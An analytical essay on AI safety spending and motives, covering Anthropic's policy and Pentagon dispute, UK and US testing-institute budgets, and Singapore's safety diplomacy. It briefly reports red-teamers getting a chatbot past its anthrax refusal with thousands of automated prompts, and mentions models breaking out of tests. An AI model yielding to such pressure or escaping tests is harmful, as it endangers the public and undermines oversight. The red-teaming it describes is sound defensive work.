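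A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 gives the critics better evidence. Calvin, the AI regulation advocate whose criticisms Amodei answered, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law. A single, fairly permissive federal rule would be cheaper for every large developer than a different rule in each state.

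Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In November he proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, so a speed limit could be expensive for the company. A company that wanted only convenient rules would be unlikely to propose one. But a proposal does little to Anthropic's business until a legislature adopts it, and Anthropic might also expect the limit to hold back its rivals.

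Its political donations are even harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about 0.4 per cent of its 2025 revenue, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company might make such a donation to prevent disasters or to gain influence over the rules. Its policy towards China is similarly mixed. Anthropic loses revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, but the export controls it supports also hold back Chinese competitors.

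### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the negotiations failed.

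On 3 March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which allowed it to prohibit contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Anthropic challenged both designations, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the mixed results. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

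The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI safety. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence of two earlier problems. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had complained that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that such a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The court considered this fear reasonable even though Anthropic had no hostile intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

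The contract was worth about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company took in the contract's value in little more than a day. The larger risk was that military contractors would stop using Claude, and the resulting loss of sales is unknown.

The dispute is evidence against the idea that Anthropic takes its positions mainly to win favour with the government. A company with that aim would probably have accepted the department's terms, but Anthropic kept its limits even after the designation had shown the consequences. It now warns investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports.

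Reputation and recruitment remain possible explanations, because some customers and researchers may admire a company that refuses to build autonomous weapons. How much the public gained is also uncertain. If another developer does the same work without the limits, Anthropic makes a sacrifice but prevents little of the harm it was worried about.

### Recruits and resignations

Safety work can also benefit a company by attracting researchers. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in it.

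Amodei has an interest in this account, and what recruits tell him may not be reliable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may cite safety whether or not it matters to them. Rivals would then get a false impression of what researchers want, but this could still benefit safety if they improved their practices to attract recruits.

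Anthropic seems to retain recruits better than its competitors, though only slightly better than Google DeepMind. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

Money could explain much of Anthropic's success in keeping staff. The company was worth $61 billion in mid-2025. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that it was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price in November 2026. Employees with shares had a strong reason to stay whatever they thought of its safety work. The 2025 retention figures are also a poor guide to the present workforce, because more than 60 per cent of the people employed in September 2026 had joined within the previous year.

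People who join a company because of its stance on safety may also leave over it. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up money to leave, so his concern was probably sincere. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expressed a similar fear without leaving. Wang and Soni report that he put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People can share this fear but disagree about whether working at a frontier developer reduces the danger.

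Coxon's resignation shows that a reputation for safety can be hard to maintain. A company that hires people because they worry about AI has to keep persuading them that it is doing enough. The resignation alone does not show that Anthropic is losing its researchers' trust, or that they would be more satisfied at a rival.

In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising complete versions of its risk reports to all employees with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people, less than 4 per cent of its workforce in September, and gives other cleared staff a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change is small, but it put security ahead of openness with staff the company wants to keep, which Anthropic would be reluctant to do if recruitment were its main motive.

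### Events that separate the motives

A safeguard that makes Claude more reliable can please customers, satisfy a regulator, attract researchers and prevent harm, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its decision to pay for one. Amodei acknowledges that people can find an ulterior motive for each of the company's costly decisions. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, though he does not regard any as a scheme.

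Observers who discount Anthropic's sacrifices because they might have served its interests should discount OpenAI's delay of its stock market listing for the same reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. That may be true, but investors had also become less enthusiastic about AI in the weeks before Anthropic's debut.

A company's safety and commercial motives conflict when a safety measure loses customers, angers the government or threatens the company's position. Anthropic accepted the loss of a military contract but withdrew its pledge to pause. Losing the contract did not threaten its place among the leading developers, but a long pause could have. These decisions are consistent with a company that accepts losses for its principles unless they endanger that place. They don't show whether the founders want to stay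 there for the sake of safety, profit or both.

A clear lead over every rival would be a better test, because Anthropic could no longer blame competition for its speed. It has promised to delay if it has such a lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise covers only highly capable models, roughly those that dramatically accelerate AI research, and Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach that level. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had a clear lead, and with OpenAI so close, it could plausibly say that it did not.

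| Motive | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Gives up income for safety even when nobody rewards it | Kept its limits on military use despite the cost, but withdrew the pledge to pause before a rival had forced the choice |
| Reputation | Spends most on faults that customers notice | Also pays for biological safeguards that it considers commercially costly; sales kept growing after it disclosed the break-ins |
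| Regulatory position | Supports rules it already meets and avoids conflict with the government | Supported SB 53 and drafted a bill that would override state laws, but fought the Defense Department in court |
| Recruitment | Favours safety practices that researchers can see, and loses staff if it disappoints them | Recruits cite its practices, by Amodei's account; Coxon left, and most staff now see less of the risk reports |

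## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Frontier developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, but governments publish budgets for the bodies that test AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although the American economy is more than seven times the size of Britain's.

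### The British budget

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so British taxpayers pay for most of its work. In June 2026, AISI's website listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had reported that the institute was backed by £360 million of government money.

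The two figures cover different periods. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, a total of £306 million up to March 2030. The remaining £54 million is probably money that AISI received before April 2025, since the institute dates from November 2023, but the newspaper did not break down its total. Mint's *AI oversight* mentions both £240 million from 2025 and an annual budget of £66 million. The £240 million is the sum of the four later years at £60 million each, not an addition to the annual budget.

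The website's £66 million figure was therefore out of date by June 2026. AISI's allocation had fallen by 9 per cent in April, before inflation, to £60 million, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations. In July, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A cheap test can make a model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is. If thorough tests cost more as models improve, £60 million will pay for fewer of them.

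In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the same sum among the measures in that month's Budget. This is half the £240 million allocated for the four years to March 2030. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million. The New York Times published its article five months before the announcement, so the new money cannot explain the article's figure, even though £240 million and £120 million also add up to £360 million.

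### The American budget

Congress gave CAISI "up to $10 million" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, put the figure at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The Trump administration made that request while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 per cent, so CAISI was evidently a priority.

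Some members of Congress want to spend more. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. By late November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti had reported on a House bill, co-written by Obernolte, that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. He hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

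An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, reported on 17 November that government funding would run out on 11 December and that Congress might pass a stopgap measure instead of full-year bills. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's spending, which would keep CAISI near $10 million for now.

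### The two budgets as shares of GDP

In 2025, Britain's GDP was about £3 trillion and America's about $30 trillion. AISI's £66 million is therefore about £22 for every million pounds of GDP, while CAISI's $10 million is about 33 cents for every million dollars. As a share of GDP, AISI's figure is about 66 times CAISI's. The exchange rate does not affect this ratio because each share is calculated within one currency, and an error of 10 per cent in either GDP figure would leave the ratio between about 59 and 73.

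Britain also spends more in absolute terms. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. This is an unusually strong example, because a small actor that contributes more than its share usually still spends less in total than a larger one.

AISI is still a small expense for Britain. It received less than 0.5 per cent of the £13.9 billion that DSIT had for research in 2025/26, and it costs each British resident about £1 a year. The ratio of 66 is due as much to how little the American government gives CAISI as to how much Britain gives AISI.

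### American spending outside CAISI

CAISI is only part of the American government's spending on AI safety. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Not all of the other $45 million goes to safety. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress describe NIST's AI work as support for innovation as well as interpretability, testing, security and evaluation.

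The table counts the whole $55 million anyway, which favours the United States, and adds the amounts proposed for CAISI.

| Budget | Amount per year | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | £22 |
| AISI, 2026/27, as planned in 2025 | £60 million | £20 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $0.33 |
| All NIST research on AI, fiscal 2026 | $55 million | $1.83 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027, as requested | $28 million | $0.93 |
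| CAISI under the $100 million proposal | $100 million | $3.33 |

Even when the US figure includes all of NIST's AI research, Britain's spending in 2025/26 is twelve times as large as a share of GDP. The $100 million proposal would give CAISI more than AISI's planned £60 million (about $80 million), though Britain's new funding could put AISI ahead again. As a share of GDP, CAISI's funding would still be only a sixth of AISI's.

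To match £22 per million, the American government would need to spend about $660 million a year, roughly $600 million more than NIST's AI budget. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, also fund research on reliable and secure AI, but there appears to be no public total, and some of the work is secret. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the table shows, though only a very large amount of uncounted safety work would close it.

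A fair comparison would also have to include British spending outside AISI. The October Budget included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Much of this money would mainly protect Britain, so it is a poor measure of the country's contribution to a global public good. The same applies to American spending on defending its own networks.

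These figures cover only government spending. The rough estimate of $246 million for Anthropic's safety computing in 2025 is nearly three times AISI's budget. American companies may well make the United States the largest spender on AI safety overall, even if its government contributes little.

### What AISI produces

AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy and operations, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of a £66 million budget, so most of the money must pay for other things, such as computing, grants and other staff. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. If its use of them does not come out of the £66 million, the budget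 understates Britain's contribution.

Much of AISI's work is trying to make models misbehave. In May 2026 the New York Times watched four of its experts ask a chatbot for help with making anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. AISI's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. They tell the company which attacks worked, and the company tries to block them. The institute says it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

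A repaired safeguard protects people in every country where criminals might have misused the model, whether or not their governments paid for the test. AISI's testing also saves the developer money by finding faults the company would otherwise have had to find itself, so some of the British contribution is in effect a subsidy to large American companies.

AISI's best-known evaluation concerned Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Most organisations could not test the model themselves, so an independent assessment was especially useful. AISI also reported that spring that models from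 Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a person. The attack would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours.

Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, is open source, so anyone can use and adapt it for free. It fits the definition of a public good better than the institute's tests do, because AISI has to decide who sees the test results.

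AISI also funds outside research. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund, enough to give at least 25 projects up to £200,000 each, for work on misuse, human oversight and protecting critical systems. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presents it as a way to strengthen British defences and encourage AI use in Britain. But researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and a government interested only in domestic benefits would probably have limited the money to British institutions.

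### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 AISI launched a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* names nine backers besides AISI, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

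Later reports put the fund at £27 million, with 60 grants awarded from more than 800 applications. These figures are less certain, since AISI's website still listed its grant funding as more than £15 million in June 2026. If they are right, the average grant was at most £450,000 and at most about one in thirteen applications succeeded. The low success rate suggests that a lack of money limits this research more than a lack of interested researchers does, although some of the rejected proposals were probably weak.

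Foreign governments, foundations and companies supply part of the fund, so Britain deserves credit for only some of it. The share British taxpayers pay is unknown without a breakdown by backer.

Other backers may have given because AISI was already involved. Amazon and Anthropic could rely on its staff to choose projects without having to build their own programmes. This would be an example of the complementarity that Cornes and Sandler describe. Anthropic's participation also suggests that it wanted more than to improve its own reputation, since a company with only that aim would have less reason to fund research under someone else's leadership. The government did, however, name Anthropic in the announcement.

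### Why Britain pays

Ministers most often cite security to justify spending on the institute. When they renamed it in February 2025, they made national security and protection from crime its founding principles. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and cooperation with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, so the new name mainly shows how the government wanted to justify the spending.

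AISI shares some of its findings only with certain government agencies and companies, so British officials can learn about a dangerous capability before most other governments do. This early access benefits Britain privately. Published findings are a public good, even if the government funded them for its own security.

Britain also gains influence over developers that are mostly foreign. techUK, a technology industry group that had lobbied for a larger AISI budget, calls the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence". Everyone benefits if that influence makes a model safer, but any investment or early access it brings to Britain is a benefit to Britain alone. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth on the same day it announced the institute's new name. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits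 to Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory. AISI's testing may not have led to either deal, but good relations with developers clearly have some value to the British economy.

London's supply of AI researchers makes AISI more productive. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But the United States has more such researchers. In Buchholz and Sandler's model, Britain would need a more than sevenfold advantage in preference and productivity combined to overcontribute. British researchers are surely not seven times as productive as American ones, so most of the difference must come from the government's preferences or from private returns.

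Those preferences came partly from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The companies AISI tests therefore helped persuade the government to create it. Sunak lost office in 2024, but the Labour government that followed kept the institute and gave it the £240 million, so the commitment does not depend only on his enthusiasm. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

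Fear of accidents probably contributed to the October 2026 increase in Britain's spending. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of tests. These incidents gave the American government at least as much reason to act, so they can help explain why Britain's spending rose but not why it was already so much higher than America's.

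### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot force a company to provide access or act on a finding, and it cannot block a release. Developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, but they do not tell its researchers how they trained their most advanced models. AISI can therefore observe that a model behaves dangerously but may be unable to find out why.

This dependence gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. There is no evidence that it has softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this because much of its research is private. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot would help criminals too. But it also prevents people outside government from judging how much the £66 million improves safety.

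Pay is another weakness. Many of AISI's staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies, and some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", which suggests they may not stay long. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was soon to be valued at $900 billion when the New York Times interviewed him.

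The British government therefore pays only part of the cost of AISI. If, for example, 50 of its researchers each gave up £500,000 a year to work there, together they would be contributing £25 million a year, more than a third of the institute's official budget.

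## Singapore and other middle powers in AI safety diplomacy

Singapore cannot pay for a testing institute as large as Britain's. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), its digital minister said the country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI". She wanted Singapore to compete on trust, and argued that smaller countries could influence international norms and standards by acting together.

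Singapore is a middle power, a state with diplomatic or technical influence but without the AI industry of the United States or China. Middle powers mostly contribute officials' time, a venue and a reputation for neutrality, which help produce research agendas, reports and shared test methods. These public goods reduce danger only if the people who build and run powerful models act on them.

### How a norm spreads

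*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs promote a new standard of conduct and persuade some governments to adopt it. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant, for example, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Governments then start to imitate each other, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to win approval, belong or think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

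States adopt a new norm through persuasion at first, and after a tipping point mainly by imitating other states. Finnemore and Sikkink say this point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage won over twenty states between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first, and the United States and Britain came ten to twenty years later, so a norm can start among states with little power.

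Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. In the campaign against land mines, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines. The United States refused to join the treaty, but the ban still spread, and each country that gave up mines reduced the harm. AI is different because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and restraint in Norway does not affect a model trained in California.

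Norm entrepreneurs also need a platform from which to reach the people they hope to persuade. A government that hosts a conference provides one.

### What the S$50 million pays for

Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), its AI Safety Institute. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the decision to 22 May 2024. Press and policy reports often say the institute has S$50 million in funding. Official pages confirm the sum, but it is the whole centre's budget. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, the public bodies Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and National Research Foundation granted the money for five years from October 2022.

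That was more than a year and a half before the centre had anything to do with a safety institute. EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* shows that the government originally wanted research on privacy, data sharing and digital identity. The grant also pays for training researchers and helping companies bring products to market. Singapore has not published what share of it goes to AI safety.

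Even so, the figure allows a rough comparison. The grant averages S$10 million a year and Singapore's GDP is about S$750 billion, so the whole centre costs about S$13 per million dollars of GDP. The planned 2026/27 budget of Britain's AISI is about £20 per million pounds of GDP, which Singapore would need S$15 million a year to match. Matching the American CAISI would take only about S$250,000. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, gives CAISI a higher budget of $15 million, which would raise that sum to S$375,000. Singapore very probably spends more than that, and so contributes more relative to GDP than the American government does through CAISI. The grant alone does not show that Singapore also contributes more than Britain on this measure.

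Singapore spends far more on making AI useful. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) describes public funding that averages at least S$200 million a year from 2025 to 2030, twenty times the centre's grant. The plan covers basic research, applied research and specialist training. Responsible AI is one of its four basic research priorities, and the ministry gives no amount for it.

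If the government divided the money equally among the three areas, and then equally among the four priorities, responsible AI would receive about S$17 million a year. If all of that went to safety, Singapore would match Britain's spending as a share of GDP. But nothing indicates an equal division, and "responsible AI" usually includes fairness and privacy. Singapore's effort could therefore be well below Britain's or close to it, depending on how much goes to safety, which the government has not disclosed.

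### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution is a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. On 26 April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on which problems in AI safety most needed research. The scientists who planned the meeting circulated a draft beforehand and revised it after several rounds of comments. The agenda sorts the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Contributors took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers.

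The second meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and combines them with practices that leading developers supplied.

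Singapore's neutrality helped it bring together staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei to work on the same text. Few other places could have gathered them all. Researchers from a Chinese government academy also took part, but neither year's list of contributors names anyone from the American federal government, so this work has not brought the two governments together.

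Singapore shared the work with foreign organisations. Four of the seven people in the 2026 secretariat came from IMDA, two from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. IMDA contributed mainly by organising other people's expertise, most of which cost Singapore little.

It is hard to tell whether the agenda has changed what researchers study. Teo mentioned offers to fund the projects that the Consensus ranked highly, but gave no names or amounts. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not help enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

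### Tests in many languages

Much of Singapore's technical work tests AI safety across languages. People can bypass a safeguard that works only in English by writing in another language, and most developers have little reason to check less widely spoken languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page describes tests of AI agents in several languages with an international network of government institutes, using Moonshot, Singapore's free evaluation software. Singapore also worked with Japan to translate safety tests, with Canada to study whether AI models grade other models' answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea to examine whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

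In Buchholz and Sandler's model, Singapore has high productivity here, because its four official languages and close ties with its neighbours let it produce these tests more cheaply than a laboratory in San Francisco could. A small budget can then yield tests that larger actors would not have produced. However, *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) reports that Singapore has an acute shortage of AI specialists and relies heavily on foreign experts, which limits how far it can expand the work.

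Singapore also chairs the group that coordinates AI governance in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials for the OECD, describes the group's guide to AI governance and ethics and its later extension to generative AI. The guides give organisations practical advice and are not law. Singapore also organised a contest in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and other Asian countries tried to provoke failures in AI models involving regional languages and values.

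Much of the regional work concerns harms that already trouble voters. In February 2026, Minister Josephine Teo advised ASEAN to begin with abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because other ministers would lose interest in a discussion that seemed too theoretical (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). This is sensible diplomacy, and the habit of cooperation may be useful later, but it means that only part of Singapore's regional effort addresses the catastrophic risks that AISI was set up to study.

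### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of international AI summits, which Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023, gave governments a larger platform. Each later host changed the agenda.

| Summit | Host | What participants agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI | National safety institutes and an international scientific report |
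| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between safety institutes | Most large developers published frameworks; the institutes formed a network and began joint tests |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 signatories, including China, endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain did not sign |
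| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration | Little that binds developers |

The first two summits produced promises that outsiders could check, such as to create an institute or publish a document. The Paris and New Delhi summits attracted more countries but gave more attention to investment, access and economic development. Groups often lose some of their original focus as they grow. Many governments in Asia and Africa had good reasons to care more about getting AI than about restraining it, and a host that wanted their signatures had to include their priorities.

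The summits became less useful for technical safety work as they grew. Singapore held its first scientific exchange two months after the Paris summit and limited it to technical research. It could do so because only about a hundred specialists had to agree, and no government had to sign anything.

### Canada, South Korea and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most lasting product of the Bletchley summit. Governments asked for a regular summary of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, like the one the United Nations' climate panel produces on global warming. Britain supplies the secretariat, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. It describes evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments with different views can support it more easily.

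The International AI Safety Report has made other contributions easier. The Singapore Consensus took many of its research problems from the report, so Singapore could start from an accepted account of the risks instead of negotiating one. Cornes and Sandler's idea of complementarity fits this case, since British and Canadian work made Singapore's more productive. Support for the report has not grown, though. The 2025 Consensus counted 33 governments behind it, and a year later Bengio and colleagues counted 29. The numbers may differ partly because the later count covers only national governments.

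Canada also funds an AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$3 a year for every million dollars of GDP, around ten times the US share for CAISI and a sixth of the UK share for AISI. As in Singapore, safety is a small part of a larger programme. The institute received about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion package, most of it for computing power and support for the AI industry.

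South Korea hosted an AI summit, set up a safety institute that tests models with Singapore and other partners, and passed the AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Unlike a summit declaration, it is legally binding, and foreign developers that want Korean customers have to take it into account. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so it is too early to tell whether any developer has changed a model because of the act.

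### What the host gains

Teo describes AI safety as part of Singapore's "value proposition" to companies and researchers. She argues that a company choosing where to build a research centre should consider whether the country is stable and well governed. If she is right, Singapore itself gains investment from its safety diplomacy.

Singapore has attracted AI companies. It signed agreements with OpenAI in May 2026, Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* reports that the Anthropic agreement covers model evaluation and incident response, and that the company opened an office the same week. Its twelve advertised jobs ranged from finance to sales.

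The timing gives little reason to think that the Consensus attracted OpenAI and Anthropic to Singapore. OpenAI had announced an office there in October 2024, six months before the first scientific exchange. Anthropic opened offices in South Korea, Japan, India and Australia before opening one in Singapore. At the Singapore opening, an Anthropic manager praised the country's standards of trust, but he also mentioned its talent and research institutions, and companies are likely to praise a host country at such events. Singapore's safety work may have added a little to its existing appeal to technology companies.

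Singapore's financial stake in Anthropic deserves more scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. The Singaporean state therefore profits when Anthropic does well, while Singapore's safety institute is to help evaluate Anthropic's models. AISI's chair sold his own Anthropic shares to avoid such a conflict of interest. Nothing indicates that GIC has influenced any evaluation, but Singapore's reputation for neutrality would suffer if people came to suspect that it had.

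Singapore also has a reason to care about AI safety besides its reputation. Teo compares AI to aviation, where Singapore builds neither Boeing nor Airbus aircraft but could not run a major airport if they were unsafe. Singaporeans use Claude nearly six times as much as their population alone would predict, the second-highest rate among 121 countries in Anthropic's index. A fault in a widely used model would therefore harm Singapore more than most countries. This exposure gives Singapore a motive similar to the one Estonia has from its border with Russia, but weaker, and it applies more to everyday failures than to a global catastrophe.

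Another possible benefit for Singapore is good relations with both Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 a Singaporean minister told a forum on China that countries with different regulations could still agree on safeguards and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Three weeks later the government signed its agreement with Anthropic, a company that refuses to sell to Chinese-owned businesses. A small trading state benefits from good relations with both sides, whether or not any agreement on AI follows. Singapore would have this motive even if it cared nothing about AI safety, so its neutrality is weak evidence of its values.

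Singapore's interest in influencing rules made elsewhere is harder to separate from the public good. Teo worries that countries may come to depend on systems they can neither control nor inspect. If Singapore persuades developers to be more open, every other country that uses their systems benefits too. Its insistence on testing models in Asian languages helps Singapore most, but it also helps several hundred million people in neighbouring countries.

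### Without Washington and Beijing

A sceptic could object that conferences are cheap and that nothing important will change unless the United States and China agree. The point about cost is largely true. Singapore has not published the cost of its exchanges, but even at S$10,000 for each of 100 participants, a meeting would cost S$1 million, or a tenth of the Digital Trust Centre's annual grant. The low cost weakens the case that Singapore is making a sacrifice, but the contribution can still be worthwhile, since a cheap meeting that produces something useful is highly productive.

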